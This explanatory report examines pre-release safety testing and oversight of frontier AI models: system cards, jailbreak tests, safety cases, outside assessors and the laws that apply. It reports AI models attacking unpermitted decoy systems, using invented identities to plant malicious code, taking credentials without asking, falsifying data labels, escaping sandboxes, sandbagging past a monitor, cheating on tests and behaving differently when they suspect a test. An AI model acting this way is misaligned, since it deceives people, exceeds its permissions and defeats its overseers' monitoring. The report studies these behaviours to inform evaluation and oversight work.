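A model's refusals can distort its score on a capability test. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's public report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how needed to make a biological weapon. The warning threshold is 80%, which is what the experts' consensus answers scored. Astra scored 63%, but it had declined to answer many questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI used the higher figure, though Astra's real knowledge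 lies somewhere between the two.

Astra exceeded the warning threshold on three of the four tests of its ability to help novices, so OpenAI rated it High in biology and chemistry. It did not reach the threshold on any of the four tests for the Critical level. Astra was below High in AI self-improvement.

### Testing Astra's safeguards and conduct

A model with Astra's hacking ability can cause harm if an attacker misuses it or if it takes unauthorised actions while working for someone with no bad intentions. OpenAI tested for both risks.

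To test for misuse, OpenAI tried to jailbreak Astra with requests for prohibited help with hacking. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage. OpenAI explains in the system card that other AI models wrote the prompts in its fixed jailbreak set specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were expected to score lower. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model it had not used in training, to check that Astra could also resist unfamiliar attacks.

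The remaining 8.5% matters because attackers can try again. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one phrasing often resists similar ones, but if they were, an attacker would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI also ran a harsher test in which an attacker adapts to the model's answers over many turns and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. Both tests left out the classifiers that screen requests in the public service, so they measured only one layer of protection.

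For unauthorised actions, OpenAI compared the two models on several tests of conduct. These are some of the results, in percentages of runs or tasks:

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a decoy during a hacking exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a reviewer that had blocked its command | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for another way in after a warning or an access error | 64% | 19% |
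| Followed improper instructions on a message board it found | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in workplace software, under standard instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Received a serious misconduct flag in replayed coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI based the decoy test on the Hugging Face break-in. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which the model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden string of text, and hid a second string in a neighbouring system that the model had no permission to attack. The neighbouring system was easier to break into, so a model that kept failing at its assigned problem could cheat by attacking that system instead.

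GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting (*Path to Astra* gives 56%). Astra never attacked it, and solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs. Astra's training penalised cheating in general but didn't include decoys of this kind, so the result is some evidence that Astra applies what it learned in new situations. But the test used only two decoy systems, both in unusually hard hacking exercises, and OpenAI cautions that it doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

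The replayed coding work was closer to ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had each model write a new one, with a simulator in place of the tools. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73, although Astra searched for credentials more often. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages without asking.

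### When two tests disagree

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a less reassuring result when it tested whether Astra would mount a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the responses of every tool, so the whole setting was artificial.

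In UK government tests, GPT-6 Astra sometimes wrote malicious contributions to an open-source project outside its assignment. It invented identities to deceive the project's developers and made some useful contributions first to win their trust. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

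These results reverse the ranking. On OpenAI's decoy test Sol behaved far worse than Astra, while on AISI's test Astra behaved worse than Sol. The classifiers can't explain this, since both tests ran without them. The tests differed in other ways:

- **The target.** OpenAI's decoy sat next to the assigned target, inside the exercise. AISI's targets were projects on what looked like the open internet.
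- **The route.** The decoy required a single break-in. The supply-chain attack took patience and deception, and Astra may be both more able and more inclined to attempt it.
- **The instructions.** A model may treat anything that nobody has mentioned as permitted.

AISI tested how the instructions affected Astra's behavior. According to OpenAI's system card, the assignment at first didn't say whether Astra could use the internet, and Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). The 12% and 29.2% figures presumably come from different sets of runs or different ways of counting, so readers shouldn't combine them.

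AISI's result could also overstate the danger. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the setting might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real networks. But AISI notes that models from other companies have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their permissions. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI released Astra.

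A release team can learn more from such a disagreement than from either result alone. The lesson for Astra is to state a task's limits explicitly and to expect more trouble when a user doesn't. Many users won't, so the safeguards also have to work when the limits are unstated.

### What a clean test proves

Several of Astra's results were zero, but a result of zero doesn't prove that a rare event never happens.

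Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs. If the runs are independent, the probability that *n* of them are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a completely clean test would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 clean runs, the bound is 1%. A model that fails 1% of the time would still pass such a test about one time in 20. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the team needs 3,000 clean runs.

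Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, ran one of the larger tests on Astra. It gave the model a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a further 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, and Astra falsified no labels. The upper bound on the falsification rate with that prompt is 3/20,000, or 0.015%.

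Even a low upper bound on the failure rate can allow many failures in a large service. If the imagined service with 1,000,000 requests a day received only requests like those in the test, the bound from 300 clean runs would allow up to 10,000 failures a day, and the bound from Apollo's 20,000 runs would allow up to 150.

The formula also relies on two assumptions that safety tests often break. The first is that trials are independent. A team that runs ten scenarios 30 times each has 300 results, but if the model's behaviour depends almost entirely on the scenario, the team effectively has ten trials. The exact bound for ten trials without a failure is 26%. The second assumption is that the test resembles actual use. AISI's change of wording shows how quickly a rate can move when conditions change, and repeating a test under the same conditions can't reveal that. Adding scenarios is therefore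 usually more useful than repeating existing ones.

### When a model suspects a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Reasoning models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and they sometimes remark there that the task looks like an evaluation. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the maximum. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment.

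Suppose that a model passes 1,000 runs without a failure, but mentions a test in its notes in 500 of them. Counting all 1,000 runs suggests an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. But users will mostly give the model real tasks, so the team needs the failure rate when the model doesn't suspect a test. Only the other 500 runs can measure that, which raises the bound to 0.6%. If the model also recognised some tests without mentioning it, the true bound is higher still, and the team can't calculate it.

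In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked for signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests without saying so. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes how they found patterns in the model's internal activity that corresponded to ideas such as "fake or suspicious content", and suppressed them. The model then mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic suspected a fairly innocent cause, that noticing a test reminds the model of its ethical principles, but a model that needs the reminder will behave worse without it.

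Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that suspicion of being tested appeared in both models' outputs more often than in those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

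Anthropic placed its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This decline may mean that the newest model respects limits better or that it is better at spotting a trap, and the escape rate alone isn't enough to tell which. Anthropic therefore also relies on monitoring during training, records of internal use, outside testing and the study of the model's internal workings.

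Developers can also make a model less likely to suspect a test by replaying real work. When OpenAI replayed its employees' tasks, Astra mentioned a test in its notes in 9.6% of cases, much less often than in Apollo's tests but more often than in the original conversations (0.76%). When OpenAI excluded every case where either model voiced suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

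A model that recognises a capability test could also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its notes caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. The experiment doesn't show that Astra would sandbag without being told to. But OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably, so relying on a capability score now partly means trusting that the model tried.

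### The safety case and the conditions of release

No single test settles whether a model may be released, so reviewers need a way to combine these results. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from other industries where failures can kill. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use safety cases to explain why they consider a system safe enough to develop or deploy.

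A safety case starts with one main claim and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support or refute. A simplified case for Astra could look like this:

- **Main claim:** Offering Astra to paying customers, with its advanced hacking abilities restricted, does not create an unacceptable risk of severe harm.
- **Claim 1:** Attackers can't get substantial help from it. The evidence is the jailbreak tests and the performance of the classifiers. A universal jailbreak, which works across a whole class of harmful requests, would refute the claim.
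- **Claim 2:** The model rarely exceeds its permissions. The evidence is the decoy test, the replayed work and the other tests of conduct. AISI's results count against it.
- **Claim 3:** If the model does exceed its permissions, monitors will catch it in time. The evidence is the share of staged misconduct that the monitors detect.

Writing the claims down also shows which of them depend on each other. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, acknowledges that Astra's notes are less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. This weakens claim 3. OpenAI responds that Astra is better behaved, so the monitors have less to catch. But OpenAI judged misconduct in the replayed work by reading the model's notes, so Astra's lower number of flags may partly reflect less revealing notes, which would weaken claim 2 too. Some of the other evidence avoids this problem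 because it rests on the model's actions, such as an attack on a decoy.

Companies that release models every few weeks also can't write a full argument from scratch each time. Anthropic instead describes how each new model changes the previous case. For Mythos 5.2, it found that greater capabilities had weakened two of its eight main claims about alignment, but it kept its conclusion because it judged the remaining evidence more than sufficient. thezvi broadly accepts the result but worries about the method, because a series of small allowances could let a company keep relying on an argument that is no longer convincing. A company could guard against this by rewriting the whole case at fixed intervals, with reviewers who didn't work on the earlier versions.

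The decision also has to record the assumptions behind the argument for release. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, planned to give defenders wider access later through its Daybreak programme, and added monitoring of the model's actions in public use. It also has no plans to offer a setting in which Astra answers without writing notes, because that would leave only its actions to monitor. If a product team later wanted to offer that setting for speed, the original approval wouldn't cover it.

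A release record should also state whether a new product that runs on an already released model needs its own review. On 29 September, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to the model's system card to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The model was the same, but an agent that works continuously has more opportunities to exceed its permissions than one that answers a question and stops.

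### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, releasing GPT-6.2

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated model it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The problem was therefore the model's behaviour, which is harder to correct from outside than a weak filter. The smaller GPT-6.1 Sol still went on sale.

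On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to paying subscribers and through its API. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that both reached Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the company's first public model to reach High in AI self-improvement. By these ratings, the new models were at least as dangerous without safeguards as the original Astra. OpenAI's everyday model had reached Critical 11 weeks after the company released its first model at that level.

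The changes OpenAI announced concern its safeguards. It extended its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) adds that OpenAI introduced extra filters for some cybersecurity requests because GPT-6.2 Astra had become much better at finding and exploiting flaws. The company had also tightened its procedures after the September training incident. Around the time of the launch, it set out its reviews between stages and signed up its four outside evaluators.

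These changes don't fully answer the concern that stopped GPT-6.1. A filter on dangerous requests can't help when a user asks for something harmless and the model exceeds its permissions while doing it. Monitoring can help, but only after the model has begun to act. Neither InfoCity nor the Romanian report gives test results on whether GPT-6.2 stays within its authorised scope, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* concentrates on performance and price. Readers therefore can't tell from these accounts whether OpenAI corrected the model's behaviour or decided that better monitoring was enough. Relying on monitoring would mean accepting more risk if the monitors fail. The most useful evidence would be GPT-6.2 Astra's result on the test that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, run under the same conditions.

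### Moving the decision before training

A gate at public release cannot prevent harm that occurs while a model is still internal. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and its September leak happened during training. Stolen weights would also be dangerous even if the developer never released the model. Developers have therefore begun to require safety arguments earlier.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to better isolate and monitor its systems. It held back a larger training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August, when the run met new security requirements. It also introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can use it widely as a coding agent.

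Anthropic has gone further and delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. It had planned to begin pretraining its next generation of models in November 2026, but postponed the start by at least six weeks, to January 2027. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei described the delay as preventive, not prompted by any incident or specific concern, and that the company may extend it.

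Teknófilo's *Anthropic retrasa el entrenamiento de su próxima IA para mejorar su seguridad* describes what Anthropic wants to improve while it delays training its next AI. It is strengthening its protections against theft of its model weights, and reviewing its pretraining data and the environments in which later training rewards some kinds of behaviour over others. Before it adopts a technical advance in training, it also wants to assess whether it could adequately supervise the result. The company is moving more than 100 additional employees to work such as security and monitoring, and is continuing smaller experiments.

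Anthropic will also try out a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that represents a new jump in ability. During that time, its researchers won't use the model to make future models more capable, but they may use it for safety work once the company considers it safe for internal use. The delay gives them time to learn the model's weaknesses before they rely on its ideas to build a successor.

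Reviewing a model before training has the advantage that nobody can steal or misuse it yet, and changing a training plan costs less than discarding a finished model. But reviewers have no model to test, so they have to predict its abilities from smaller models and earlier generations, and they can miss a sudden jump in ability. A safety case written at this stage therefore has to rely on the strength of the security measures and a commitment to stop if tests during training go badly, and the finished model still has to be tested.

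### Developers who set and mark their own exam

A common objection is that the same company defines the thresholds, designs most of the tests, interprets the results and profits from the release. It can also change the rules, as Anthropic did in February. thezvi raises this objection about Mythos 5.2. He agrees with most of Anthropic's conclusions, but complains that the company collects a lot of data and then makes an impressionistic judgement, without stating beforehand what result would have crossed the threshold.

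Anthropic's biology exercise illustrates thezvi's complaint. Teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 on demanding research scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its threshold for help with novel biological weapons. thezvi agrees, but he can't tell whether 30 working days, or a feasibility score of 5, would have changed the answer.

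Numerical thresholds are of limited help. OpenAI sets them for its biology tests, often based on human experts' scores, but treats them only as indications. Models now score too highly on two of the tests that Astra passed for the results to be informative, so OpenAI may retire those tests. Replacing an outdated test is reasonable, but each replacement lets the company set the threshold again.

The sharpest dispute concerns Anthropic's threshold for AI research, which a model reaches if it doubles the company's rate of progress. Anthropic stated that internal use of Mythos 5.2 had not doubled its progress. Shortly before, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. METR repeated its calculation 100 times with varied data, and 32 of the results were 2 or higher. thezvi argues that, given this evidence,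 Anthropic could not confidently deny a doubling.

The estimate doesn't settle the question, because it was for a newer internal model. Mythos 5.2 was somewhat less capable, so its effect was probably smaller. But the two models were close in capability, and an interval that extends well past 2 is a poor basis for a firm "no". A company whose policy is meant to be cautious should treat such a result as OpenAI treated Astra in August, when it acted because it couldn't rule out the Critical level.

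Developers reply that they can give their own testers full access to a model and its training history, which outsiders rarely get. They also bring in outside assessors. AISI, METR and the company Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, while AISI and Apollo tested Astra. Developers publish unfavourable results too. OpenAI's system card includes AISI's simulated attacks, the decline in what monitors can learn from Astra's notes, and examples of Astra exceeding its permissions. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the card to emphasise that an absence of failures in its tests doesn't prove reliability. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that a bad result can stop a commercially valuable product.

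These replies make it less likely that a company fabricates a passing result, but they don't remove the conflict of interest. Apollo had three days to test Astra, and the company could have released the model whatever Apollo found. Publishing bad results lets readers challenge the release decision, but usually after the model is in use.

According to thezvi, the day after Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, it updated its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, to state that it had reached the research threshold. Anthropic explained that the policy applies when it observes or expects the acceleration described by the threshold, and that it had based the decision on what it expected from future models. The system card's statement that Mythos 5.2 fell short of the threshold can therefore still be true. But customers who read only the card would not have learned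 that the company had met the threshold, as investors did a day later.

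## Outside checks and legal duties before release

US law required the filing in which Anthropic told investors about its research threshold. Laws on releasing AI models are newer and less demanding. The main EU and US laws require developers to produce documents, but not to get a licence before offering a frontier model to the public. Outsiders can examine a model before release mainly when its developer agrees.

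### Documents, deadlines and fines

| Jurisdiction | Trigger | Document owed | Deadline | Recipient | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | Training with more than 10²⁵ calculations | A notice; for companies that sign the Code, also a safety framework and a report on each model | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold; model report by release | The Commission's AI Office | No advance approval, but since August 2026 the Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model |
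| California: SB 53 | Release of a new model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | A transparency report; developers with revenue above $500 million also owe a safety framework | Report by release; serious incidents within 15 days | The public; incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services | None; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier models from developers with revenue above $500 million | A safety framework and incident reports | Incidents within 72 hours | The public and a state office for AI oversight | None; fines |
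| US federal: executive order of June 2026 | New models from certain AI companies | None; companies volunteer the model for review | Before release | Federal government | None under the order |

The Commission's power is the closest to a veto, but if a model report arrives on release day, officials cannot use that power before release unless they learn of a problem some other way. Developers must start assessing risks long before release. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes Commission guidelines under which a model's life begins with its main pretraining run and risk assessment continues throughout.

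METR wrote an example framework to illustrate the European and Californian requirements. In it, a hypothetical developer runs quick tests whenever the effective computing power used in training doubles, and before it gives the model new tools or lets new teams use it. The developer does a full assessment before release and, for its most capable model, usually repeats it at least every six months. METR doesn't claim that following the framework would make a model acceptably safe.

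California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, a briefing from the law firm Jenner & Block, calls it the first US law to regulate frontier developers. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes their own promises legally binding. But each company writes its own framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 therefore gave California no obvious way to stop Anthropic from adding its exception for competition in February.

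That month, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI rejected the claim, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). The model was already on sale, so even a successful case would have led to a fine after its release.

California and Delaware can also constrain OpenAI through 20 concessions that their attorneys general obtained when they allowed the company, then under a nonprofit's control, to become a public benefit corporation. Not For Private Gain (2026) considers one of these the most important. It requires directors making decisions about safety and security to consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. This requirement could cover a decision to release a dangerous model, but it would be hard to enforce because a state would have to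 show that the directors had considered something else, such as revenue.

### Federal testing and the limited release of GPT-5.6

Since 2024, the US government has tested models before release under agreements with their developers. That August, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, as FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported. The institute, part of the Commerce Department, is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

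OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers at CAISI found two security flaws in the released version of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. The flaws at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. CAISI then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time and could let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. Early access had helped CAISI's team understand the system, but customers were already using the agent when the attack succeeded.

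On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invites certain AI companies to submit new models for government review before release. Although voluntary, the review influenced the release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI gave to a small group of partners on 26 June instead of the public. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had reportedly asked for access to the model.

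OpenAI's public statement describes a weaker role for the government. According to the company, officials asked for a limited preview, and OpenAI told them which partners were taking part, which is different from having each one approved. If Altman's reported remark was accurate, officials controlled access to a commercial product under an order that gave them no formal power to do so. If the public statement is more accurate, officials could object to a customer, but OpenAI had the final say.

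OpenAI expected the preview to last a couple of weeks and hoped cooperating would lead to a wider release. It objected to making the arrangement permanent because this would keep the best tools from users, businesses and people who defend computer systems. A company may find it hard to refuse a government's voluntary request when that government can impose binding rules, such as the export controls it placed on Claude Fable 5.

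On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord is legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". The accord has had at least some influence, since ITPro quotes OpenAI linking its November agreements with outside assessors to its commitments under the accord.

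### How outside assessors work

To judge an outside assessment, a reader needs to know how long the assessors had, which version of the model they tested and whether the developer could stop them from publishing.

The EU's Code of Practice considers at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, appropriate for most tests of systemic risk. Assessors have usually had less. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, compiled published figures up to April 2026, using an AI model for the research and checking some of its results. These are some of the figures:

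| Model | Assessor | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 2 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | 3 working days |

METR first received a version of GPT-5 four weeks before release, and its testing took three weeks. Many developers don't publish how long outside testers get, so this case may not be typical.

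Outside evaluators who get too little time with a model can end up giving no assessment. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, so it declined to give a formal assessment. A release record should list this as a missing test, because "assessed by Apollo" would suggest that the model had passed.

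For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had better access than many earlier assessors. It received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited chain of thought. The main result was still unclear. METR measures a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol exploited faults in the tests or broke their rules more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. The estimate depended on how METR counted this cheating:

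- Counting it as failure gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400.
- Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours.

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement, but it concluded that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion partly on the long-term trend in AI and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so an outside assessment can still depend on the developer's own evidence.

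METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. Both sides informally understood the approval as a check for confidential information, and METR didn't change any conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

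OpenAI had described similar terms a year earlier in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Outsiders could publish freely about tests they ran on a released model, but they needed OpenAI's approval to publish results from testing before release. The company also had the final say over what appeared in its system cards.

Outside reviews are often published too late to affect the release. METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its developer's work appeared on 12 March, five weeks after the model's release (METR, 2026). METR's *Updates* lists October and November reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. These reviews can expose weak arguments before a company reuses them for its next model, but they can't serve as a release gate for the current one.

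They also leave readers with evidence they can't check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on unpublished material, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR tries to indicate where this material informed its own conclusions, so readers at least know when they are relying on METR's word.

### Assessors inside the company

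METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's misconduct. It would worry more if a future model appeared to misbehave much less, because the model might have learned to hide its misconduct from monitors. Testing the finished model can't rule this out. Assessors would need deep access to the company's internal systems, which is a strong argument for embedding them in the company for weeks or months.

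Anthropic and OpenAI promised such assessors in September 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted them to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access". By mid-October, Anthropic had admitted METR. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which studies AI behaviour) and Goodfire (which analyses the internal workings of models).

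| Assessor | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Its findings, without a veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would catch them | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential details, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
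| METR at OpenAI | Misconduct in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards successful behaviour | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and cover enough | Nothing about models that exist only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The model's internal workings during training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

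Safety researchers complained that OpenAI had delivered less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors had very narrow access (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). She said only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

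Apollo's terms support part of this complaint. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. thezvi adds that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. An employee who wants to report a serious problem may still hesitate if Apollo has to involve OpenAI first.

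OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information while working with outsiders. All three had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in and consider the new programme a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called the promise "an awkward overpromise". They may have a grievance against their former employer, but the terms that Apollo and OpenAI published also suggest a retreat. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's first assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misconduct METR had proposed.

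thezvi's most serious objection concerns the choice of subjects. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could find that a monitoring system works well without learning whether managers had ignored its warnings before a release.

OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and the company has a process for confirming what they learn informally. It has also discussed a second assessment by METR and an eight-week follow-up by Transluce in early 2027, which would examine how test results affect release decisions.

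Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise, but only with METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says METR's staff have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic plans to give other assessors less access. Those with the least, such as SecureBio, need approval to publish. An intermediate group will be able to publish without it, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly.

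The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, also from Reuters, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what assessors published. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports. The companies worried that assessors might carry trade secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion would protect secrets by preventing people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, but there are few experts to share between the companies.

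Staffing also limits outside checks, even when reviewers have broad access. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". They would have to read the company's internal reports while designing their own tests, so some material would go unreviewed.

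Embedded assessments also run on a slower schedule than releases. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 the day after it signed the four agreements, too soon for any of the new assessments to inform the decision. A company that wants embedded assessors to serve as a release gate has to decide beforehand which findings would delay a launch.

### Who should be able to stop a release

Under all these arrangements, the developer can still release a model that its assessors consider unsafe, which is the main argument for giving a public authority the legal power to stop a release. A fine can deter a careless release, but it can't recover published weights or undo an attack on a hospital. The developer also chooses the assessors and negotiates what they see. Some experts told Reuters that without legislation and agreed standards, AI companies could dictate how others examine their systems.

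Opponents of such a power worry about delay and political favouritism. Delay is harmful if attackers already have comparable models and defenders must wait for a better one, but it may prevent harm if the new model would be the first of its kind. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have argued that spreading powerful AI widely is safer than concentrating it. They compare AI safeguards to seat belts and better roads, which made driving safer without stopping people from driving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

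The GPT-5.6 preview gives some reason to worry about favouritism. If officials approve customers one by one without published criteria, a rejected company can't tell whether it failed a security check or displeased someone in government. A developer that criticises the administration might also expect a slower review. Written criteria and a right of appeal would reduce this risk but lengthen the review.

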